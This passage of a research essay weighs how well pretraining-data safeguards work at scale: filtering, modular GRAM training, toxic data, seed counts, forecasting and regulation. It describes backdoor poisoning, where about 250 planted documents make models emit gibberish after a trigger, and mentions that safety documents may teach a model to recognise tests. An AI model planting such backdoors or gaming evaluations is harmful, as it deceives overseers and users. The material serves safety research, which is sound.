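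In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues gave this weakness less weight, partly because anyone with a search tool could read the documents without a model's help. By autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) thought this had been a mistake shaped by the chatbots of the time, and that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic. O'Brien can write code unaided but still gains a lot from AI agents that run experiments around the clock, and an attacker could benefit in the same way. O'Brien now expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

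That forecast doesn't contradict the experiments. The filter's effect on stored knowledge may keep growing with scale while that knowledge becomes less important to what an agent can do. In that case, premise 4 fails for training data, because exam questions answered from memory are no longer a good measure of the danger.

### Separate modules for dangerous subjects

Even a perfect filter would remove some knowledge that virologists and security engineers need. Developers could train a filtered model for most users and a second model, with the removed text included, for vetted specialists. Roland and colleagues developed a method called GRAM that takes less compute and adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. In their 800-million-parameter models, text about virology always updated the virology module but updated the shared parameters only about half the time. Deleting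 the module then left a model that performed much like one trained without virology text, so one training run could replace five filtered ones.

GRAM has a particular advantage over filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text, so an ordinary filter let the unlabelled dangerous documents through. The filtered models then predicted the forbidden subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85 per cent of its training, while the GRAM models did only as well as it had after 60 per cent. Once a module has started to specialise, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

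Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. It warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Nobody knows yet how post-training would affect the separation, and a user could still supply the missing documents in a prompt.

### Counts and shares

The experiment with missing labels raises the question of how many harmful documents a filter can safely miss. For backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger phrase, the answer hardly depends on the size of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters. They included a small number of documents intended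 to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked about equally well at every model size, across three seeds. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest one's. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed. The minimum number needed may therefore vary somewhat with model size, between 100 and 250, but not by anything like the 22-fold difference in the amount of training text.

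A larger corpus dilutes the harmful documents, while a larger model learns more from each example, so the two effects may roughly cancel. But dilution alone had little effect. When Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text, the number of harmful documents still mattered more than their share of the text. They found the same when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

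A team that assumed an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data would badly underestimate the risk. From the result at 600 million parameters, it would predict that an attacker needs about 5,400 documents at 13 billion parameters, when 250 were enough. For a run of 18 trillion tokens, it would predict 375,000. Nobody has published the true number for a run of that length, and the number needed may not stay constant at that scale. Still, a percentage of harmful documents that was safe in a small model may not be safe in a larger one.

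Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, so premise 5 remains open. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. More complex behaviours may also need more documents.

Whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters depends on what they teach. Share seems to matter for Gu and colleagues' biographies, since repeating them thousands of times didn't help while their share was too low. Those biographies held many separate facts, whereas a backdoor is a single lesson. Ordinary text also rarely contains the backdoor's trigger, so little in the rest of the corpus competes with that lesson.

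The distinction also affects filters. Suppose dangerous documents make up 0.01 per cent of a corpus, each is 1,000 tokens long, and a filter catches 99 per cent of them. A proxy's 20 billion training tokens would include 20 of the missed documents, and a large model's 18 trillion would include 18,000. If the danger comes from one simple lesson, a filter that works for the proxy could fail completely in the large run. Filtering looks more promising when the danger comes from a broad subject. Rathi and Radford's classifiers also made mistakes, and their larger models were trained on many more of the missed passages, yet filtering still became more effective up to 1.8 billion parameters. A safety team should report both the number of harmful documents that remain and their share, since either could be the better guide.

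### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Some harmful text may even be useful. In 2025, Kenneth Li and colleagues added posts from the forum 4chan to the training data of models with about 1 billion parameters. The added text gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards. Mohri and colleagues cite this as a case where seemingly bad data helps. The cleaner corpus would look better in a test that stopped after pretraining, so premise 5 may fail here too.

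Removing knowledge had a different effect when Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model generalised badly and also refused many harmless questions.

Rathi and Radford argue that the two findings are compatible. A model with no medical training can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way, so a model must have seen them used that way to recognise it. Consistent with this, their filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, which suggests that filtering would make it hard to allow some questions about a removed subject while refusing others.

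No larger test of Li and colleagues' result seems to have been published. The result is consistent with Sam and colleagues' finding, at 1.7 billion parameters, that the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding, and with one of Tice and colleagues' results at 6.9 billion. But both of those studies tested different kinds of text. The benefit of adding toxic text could well fade with scale. Larger models learn rarer patterns, and a long training run includes a lot of toxic text even when its share is tiny, so a frontier model may already represent toxicity clearly without any additions. A developer has reason to check whether removing all toxic text makes later safety training harder, but little reason yet to add more.

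## How much evidence a safety finding about training data needs

Li and colleagues' result on toxic text comes from a single model size, as do most other safety findings about training data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. That is sensible, but developers still have to decide which findings to act on. The five premises suggest tests that a study can pass or fail:

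| Premise | What the study should do | What would fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The difference is not chance | train several models per recipe, with different seeds | an interval for the effect that includes zero |
| 2. Incidental settings don't decide it | tune the learning rate for each recipe and match repetition | a sign that flips between two reasonable settings |
| 3. Size doesn't change the sign | test at least three sizes, state the dose as a count and a share, and forecast a larger run | a change of sign, or a larger run that misses the forecast |
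| 4. The measure stands for what is wanted | use tests unlike the intervention documents, including agent tests | an effect only on questions close to the documents |
| 5. Later training leaves the effect in place | measure again after realistic post-training | an effect that disappears |

König and colleagues sort such problems into four kinds of validity: statistical (premise 1), internal (whether the estimate reflects cause and effect), external (whether the estimate carries over to the target) and construct (premise 4). They consider construct validity a minor concern for proxy models, because researchers can run the same test on small and large models. In safety research, the large model's test often can't be used on a small one, so the team has to replace the test as well as the model.

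### How many training runs

Suppose that models trained on the same recipe with different seeds have scores with a standard deviation of σ. A team trains n models with an intervention and n without it, so the experiment has two arms. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is σ√(2/n). At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found a σ of up to 2 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points with three seeds per arm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 per cent significance level, the team needs

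$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm. For a difference of 1 point, that is about 63. The team usually has to estimate σ from the same few runs, which raises the number slightly. The costs below use Tice and colleagues' figures of about 20,000 H100-hours and $35,000 for each 6.9-billion-parameter model:

| True difference | Runs per arm | H100-hours, both arms | Cost |
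|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 64 | 2,560,000 | $4.5 million |
| 2 points | 17 | 680,000 | $1.2 million |
| 4 points | 6 | 240,000 | $420,000 |
| 8 points | 3 | 120,000 | $210,000 |
| 36 points | 2 | 80,000 | $140,000 |

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so by the formula an effect of 36 points needs about 1/1,300 as many runs as an effect of 1 point. One run per arm would be enough if the team already knew σ; the second run is needed only to measure it.

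Tice and colleagues had one run per arm and no estimate of σ for their own test. Chance could explain the 36-point benefit of good examples before post-training only if σ were about 13 points, which is hard to believe. For the 22-point benefit after post-training, σ would have to be about 8. For the 8-point advantage of the model trained on bad examples throughout, a σ of 3 would be enough, and that isn't far above what Magnusson and colleagues found on ordinary tests. Tice and colleagues defend their single runs by citing research in which training was surprisingly stable across seeds. This is a reasonable defence of the two large effects but not of the 8-point one.

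Single runs are normal in this field. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) says pretraining comparisons of this size rarely repeat seeds, and cites two recent ones, at 1 to 8 billion parameters, that used one run per method. When teams do repeat runs, large effects tend to hold while small ones vary. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short stage of training on artificial tasks before ordinary pretraining. Across three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the effect on every task category kept its sign, but the effect on one grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

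Three seeds can give strong evidence when the gap between training methods is much larger than the spread between runs of the same method. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), two training methods differed by 4 to 5 points on the main score, while runs of the same method differed by a small fraction of a point. Every run of one method beat every run of the other, but that ordering alone would be weak evidence, because with three runs per method it happens by chance one time in ten, counting both directions.

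Intervals based on only a few runs also need to be wider than the usual two standard errors. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses 4.3 standard errors for an average over three seeds. For a difference between two arms, the half-width of the 95 per cent interval is 4.3 times the measured spread with two runs per arm and 2.3 times with three, so a third run in each arm nearly halves the uncertainty.

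### Why more prompts don't replace more seeds

Tice and colleagues' error bars come from asking each question in eight formats, with four wordings and both orders of the answers. This measures how much one trained model's score depends on phrasing. A second run on the same documents would produce a different model with its own average, and no number of prompts put to the first model can reveal it. For one run and k prompts, the variance of the measured score is roughly

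$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{k}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between training runs and 3 points between prompts. With eight prompts, the error bar from prompts alone is 1.1 points, but the true standard error is 2.3. With 800 prompts, the error bar shrinks to 0.1, but the true standard error only falls to 2.0. Adding prompts therefore shrinks the error bar much more than it reduces the true uncertainty. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the error that researchers usually report.

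Claims that an intervention makes no difference need repeated runs too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how the software around a model changes its safety scores, counts two conditions as equivalent only if the evidence places the difference within 2 points. With a σ of 2 points, a team would need about 18 runs per arm for an 80 per cent chance of showing this, even if the true difference were zero. OpenAI trained one model per condition when it retested Tice and colleagues' documents, so its agent tests are good evidence against a large benefit in that pipeline but can't rule out a benefit of a few points.

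### Settings, sizes and dose

Tuning matters most in the smallest models, which are unfortunately the ones teams have the budget to train repeatedly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random training settings on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A team picking settings at random would need 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger for a 95 per cent chance of getting that close. Even that isn't very close, because 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 in loss per token, which is more than the gap between many data recipes.

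Lourie and colleagues changed the model while holding the data fixed, and they expect research on data to need somewhat different methods. Still, their results suggest that a safety team should search widely over settings at its smallest model size, separately for each recipe.

Testing two sizes gives a trend but no way to check it, so three is the minimum. The team should report the effect at each size, not just the scores, along with an interval for the forecast. If x is the logarithm of model size and each measured effect has standard error s, a straight line through three sizes gives a forecast with standard error

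$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{(x_{\text{target}}-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

Suppose a safeguard helps by 10 points at 1, 3.2 and 10 billion parameters, with three seeds per arm at each size and a σ of 2. The forecast for 1 trillion parameters is also 10 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 21. A benefit that looks stable over a tenfold range is therefore compatible with a slight reversal at 100 times the largest size, even if the trend is a straight line. Testing at 0.1, 1 and 10 billion instead narrows the interval to 3 to 17. Spreading the sizes widely is better, as long as the smallest model can show the behaviour.

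Stating the dose as both a count and a share of the training data lets a second team repeat the experiment at another size. If the team can run one more comparison, it should keep the same count in one large run and the same share in another. The count mattered for a backdoor and the share mattered for rare facts, but nobody knows which matters for documents about well-behaved AI systems.

### Writing the forecast down first

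König and colleagues argue that small experiments alone can never establish that a result carries over to a larger model. Someone has to train the larger model and test it. That test is stronger evidence if the team writes down its prediction beforehand, because otherwise almost any outcome can seem to fit the trend.

Wang and Kanamori did some of this in their work on repeated data. They chose which pass counts to compare, and settled on six pairs of runs, before looking at any loss from their first experiment at 520 million parameters. They also report a failed forecast. Based on their models of 35 and 50 million parameters, they expected 24 passes to be best at 80 million, and their list of nearby candidates was 16, 24 and 36. The best number was 8. A reader who saw only the successful forecasts would trust the method too much.

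Formal preregistration, in which researchers publicly register their plan before an experiment, is standard in some other fields. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls it almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Its own preregistered plan covered 29 choices that could affect the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that without such plans, researchers can stop once the results look good, switch outcomes or report selectively, much as psychologists once did. *Reproducibility* (2025) says AI publication venues don't require preregistration and proposes that they should, but acknowledges that researchers in other fields find it stressful and slow.

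*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends that researchers who use language models as research tools commit to their analysis before the model that will test it exists, so that nobody can adjust the analysis to that model. This suits training data particularly well, because a team planning a larger training run does not yet have the larger model. The team could register the expected effect with an interval, the rule for scaling the dose, the tests, the post-training, and the result that would count as failure.

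It is uncertain how far ahead such a forecast can reach. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller Pythia models to predict the 12-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful only if the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. This result covers one benchmark and one family of models, and forecasting the difference between two recipes is probably harder than forecasting a score. If the same limit applied to a run of 10²⁶ operations, the largest test would need 10²⁴, enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Tice and colleagues' models used about 2.3 × 10²² operations, 4,400 times less than the target.

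### Tests and post-training

A safety test should differ from the intervention documents in format as well as subject. *Safety Under Scaffolding* gave several models the same sycophancy questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-ended version. If the format alone can change which model looks best, a two-option test on its own is a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

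Documents about AI safety may also teach a model what safety tests look like. OpenAI lists this as an open problem with its own experiment, because the documents could lower the measured rate of bad behaviour by making the model better at recognising tests. A study should therefore include some tests that the model is unlikely to recognise, and check whether the benefit is smaller on those.

Teams can also save money by adding the documents to a finished model through fine-tuning, but this tests a different intervention from including them in pretraining. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Models memorize examples much better from several passes of fine-tuning than from a single pass early in pretraining, so fine-tuning experiments overstate how much private text a model would leak. Fine-tuning could exaggerate a safety effect for the same reason.

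For premise 5, the best post-training to use is the kind the target model will get, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and tool use. Outsiders usually don't know what that is, but they can at least use a public pipeline that includes reinforcement learning and measure the effect at several points during it. An effect that halves with each stage probably won't survive a company's much longer training, while one that levels off might.

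### A ladder of claims

Few studies will pass every test, and many decisions don't require them to. The ladder below synthesizes the evidence in the earlier sections and is not an established standard. Every level assumes that the settings were tuned and that the tests don't resemble the training documents.

| Level | Evidence | Decisions it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shown at one size | several seeds, or an effect far larger than any plausible spread between runs | paying for larger tests; adding the intervention on top of existing safeguards if it is cheap and easy to drop |
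| 2. Stable across sizes | at least three sizes, with the trend in the effect and its uncertainty | using it by default in the next model; choosing between versions of it |
| 3. Forecast and confirmed at a larger size | a written forecast, then a larger run whose result falls within it | building an expensive pretraining run around it; counting it as one of several protections |
| 4. Confirmed in a production pipeline | a comparison with an untreated model at or near full scale, after full post-training, with agent tests and deliberate attacks | relaxing or removing another safeguard, for that model and close successors |

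Tice and colleagues' main finding is at level 1, as is O'Brien and colleagues' finding about their filter for biological threats. The finding that filters have a growing effect on what a model knows is close to level 2, as is Souly and colleagues' finding that planting a backdoor takes a near-constant number of documents. No public safety finding about pretraining data seems to have reached level 3. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a production model but doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

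A developer doesn't have to go through the levels in order. A proper comparison at full scale would answer the question for that model, regardless of the results from smaller models. A failure at level 1 is also a weak reason to drop an idea, since Baines and colleagues' documents had almost no effect at 4 billion parameters and a large effect at 12 billion.

### When weaker evidence is enough

How much evidence a decision needs depends mostly on what happens if the finding is wrong. Suppose that acting on it brings a benefit b if it holds in the large model and a loss l if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that it holds is greater than

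$$\frac{l}{b+l}$$

In an invented example, a developer can add documents that would prevent harm worth 10 units if they worked and waste 3 units of money and performance if they failed. The developer should add them if the finding that they work has more than a 23 per cent chance of holding. Using the same finding to justify switching off a classifier that screens users' requests would save 1 unit if the documents work but lose 50 if they don't, so the finding would need a 98 per cent chance of holding.

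The case for strict standards is strongest for decisions like the second. Releasing a model's parameters is the clearest example, because nobody can recall them if the filter turns out not to work. False assurance can also build up slowly. A team might add some documents to the training data because doing so takes little effort, then list them as a protection in the model's safety report. A few years later, someone could cite that report as a reason to spend less on monitoring.

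There is also a good case for looser standards. Developers routinely rely on level 1 or 2 evidence when they change training data to improve capability. If only safety changes required level 4 evidence, companies would make fewer of them. Data added late in training is also easy to remove from the next version. OpenAI chose to test midtraining partly because midtraining changes are easier to make safe and therefore more likely to be adopted.

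The comparison with capability is imperfect because safety mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. If a capability team picks the wrong data, its benchmarks will probably reveal the mistake within weeks. A safeguard that doesn't work may look fine until someone attacks the model or the model gets a real opportunity to misbehave. Additions can also have side effects, as when good examples throughout training lowered the average capability of Tice and colleagues' model by 4 points. On balance, level 1 evidence seems enough for an addition that leaves every other protection in place, provided the developer checks for side effects and doesn't count the addition as a protection yet. Removing a protection that already works requires at least level 4 evidence.

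### What each level costs

These rough figures again use Tice and colleagues' price, and assume that larger runs use chips equally efficiently:

| Level | A minimal design | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | three runs per arm at 6.9 billion parameters | 120,000 | $210,000 |
| 2 | the same at 0.69, 2.2 and 6.9 billion | 133,000 | $230,000 |
| 3 | one run per arm at 10²⁴ operations | 1.8 million | $3.1 million |
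| 4 | one untreated run at 10²⁶ operations | 88 million | $150 million |

Level 2 costs only 11 per cent more than level 1, because the smaller models it adds take so little compute. Testing interventions late in training is cheaper still. Midtraining was 9 per cent of Tice and colleagues' base training, so another midtraining run from the same pretrained model would cost around $3,000. Such runs would miss any variation that comes from pretraining, but they would be much better than none.

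Level 3 is too expensive for most academic groups. Kyle O'Brien has said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, the organisations behind much of the public work on safety data, wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the compute. But for a company planning a run of 10²⁶ operations, two runs at a hundredth of that size add only 2 per cent to the cost. Level 4 is expensive even for such a company, unless it is testing changes to midtraining or post-training, because both versions can then share one pretraining run.

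Outsiders could get more access in other ways. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, sets up a public computing cluster called CalCompute for startups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *Position* (2025) proposes requiring AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their largest models, on the grounds that safety methods developed on small models reliably transfer to large ones. Its main evidence comes from steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Researchers can learn a steering vector in a model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translate it for a much larger one. On most measures, the translated vectors came within 5 to 10 per cent of ones made directly for the larger model.

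That is encouraging for steering, but it concerns changes to finished models. Findings about filtering and repetition have reversed in large models, so "reliably" is too strong for changes to training data. Analog models would still be useful, especially if companies released them in pairs, one trained with a data safeguard and one without.

### What the rules require

No published rule seems to require evidence about how a safeguard in pretraining data scales. The most detailed text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says that the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

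The chapter gives filtering and cleaning training data as the first of eight examples of safety measures, but companies that sign don't have to use it. The measures they choose must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Before releasing a model, they send the EU's AI Office a report with a high-level description of the training data, every safety measure and its limitations. They must give the AI Office more detail on request, but the public gets at most a summary.

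The Code also sets scientific standards for evaluations, which must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. Its suggestions for showing internal validity include using large enough samples and measuring statistical power. But these standards apply to tests of an existing model, so a company could meet them when testing a filtered model and still not know what the filter had changed.

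Another provision has a similar gap. It normally requires companies to give outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, so that the evaluators can see what the model could do without those measures. This works for refusals and for classifiers that screen requests, because a company can leave them out or switch them off. But a company can't switch off a pretraining filter after training, so an unfiltered version exists only if the company trained one.

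SB 53 is less specific. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The frameworks cover, among other subjects, the use of third parties to assess how well safeguards work, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out many of the stricter requirements, including those that applied before training, of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, so the law may not cover them.

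Industry guidance is cautious about how well data filtering works. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up, lists filtering among the ways to limit a model's dangerous abilities. It describes the effectiveness of these methods as an active area of research and warns that prompts and fine-tuning can supply the knowledge that filtering removed.

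Regulators could close much of the gap without a new law. The EU Code already calls for companies to describe each safety measure's limitations. For a data safeguard, the AI Office could ask them to include the dose, the model sizes and number of seeds tested, any forecast and its outcome, and the post-training that came before the final tests. A company could write "tested at one size, one seed, no reinforcement learning" in a minute, and the AI Office would then know not to accept the safeguard as a substitute for anything else.
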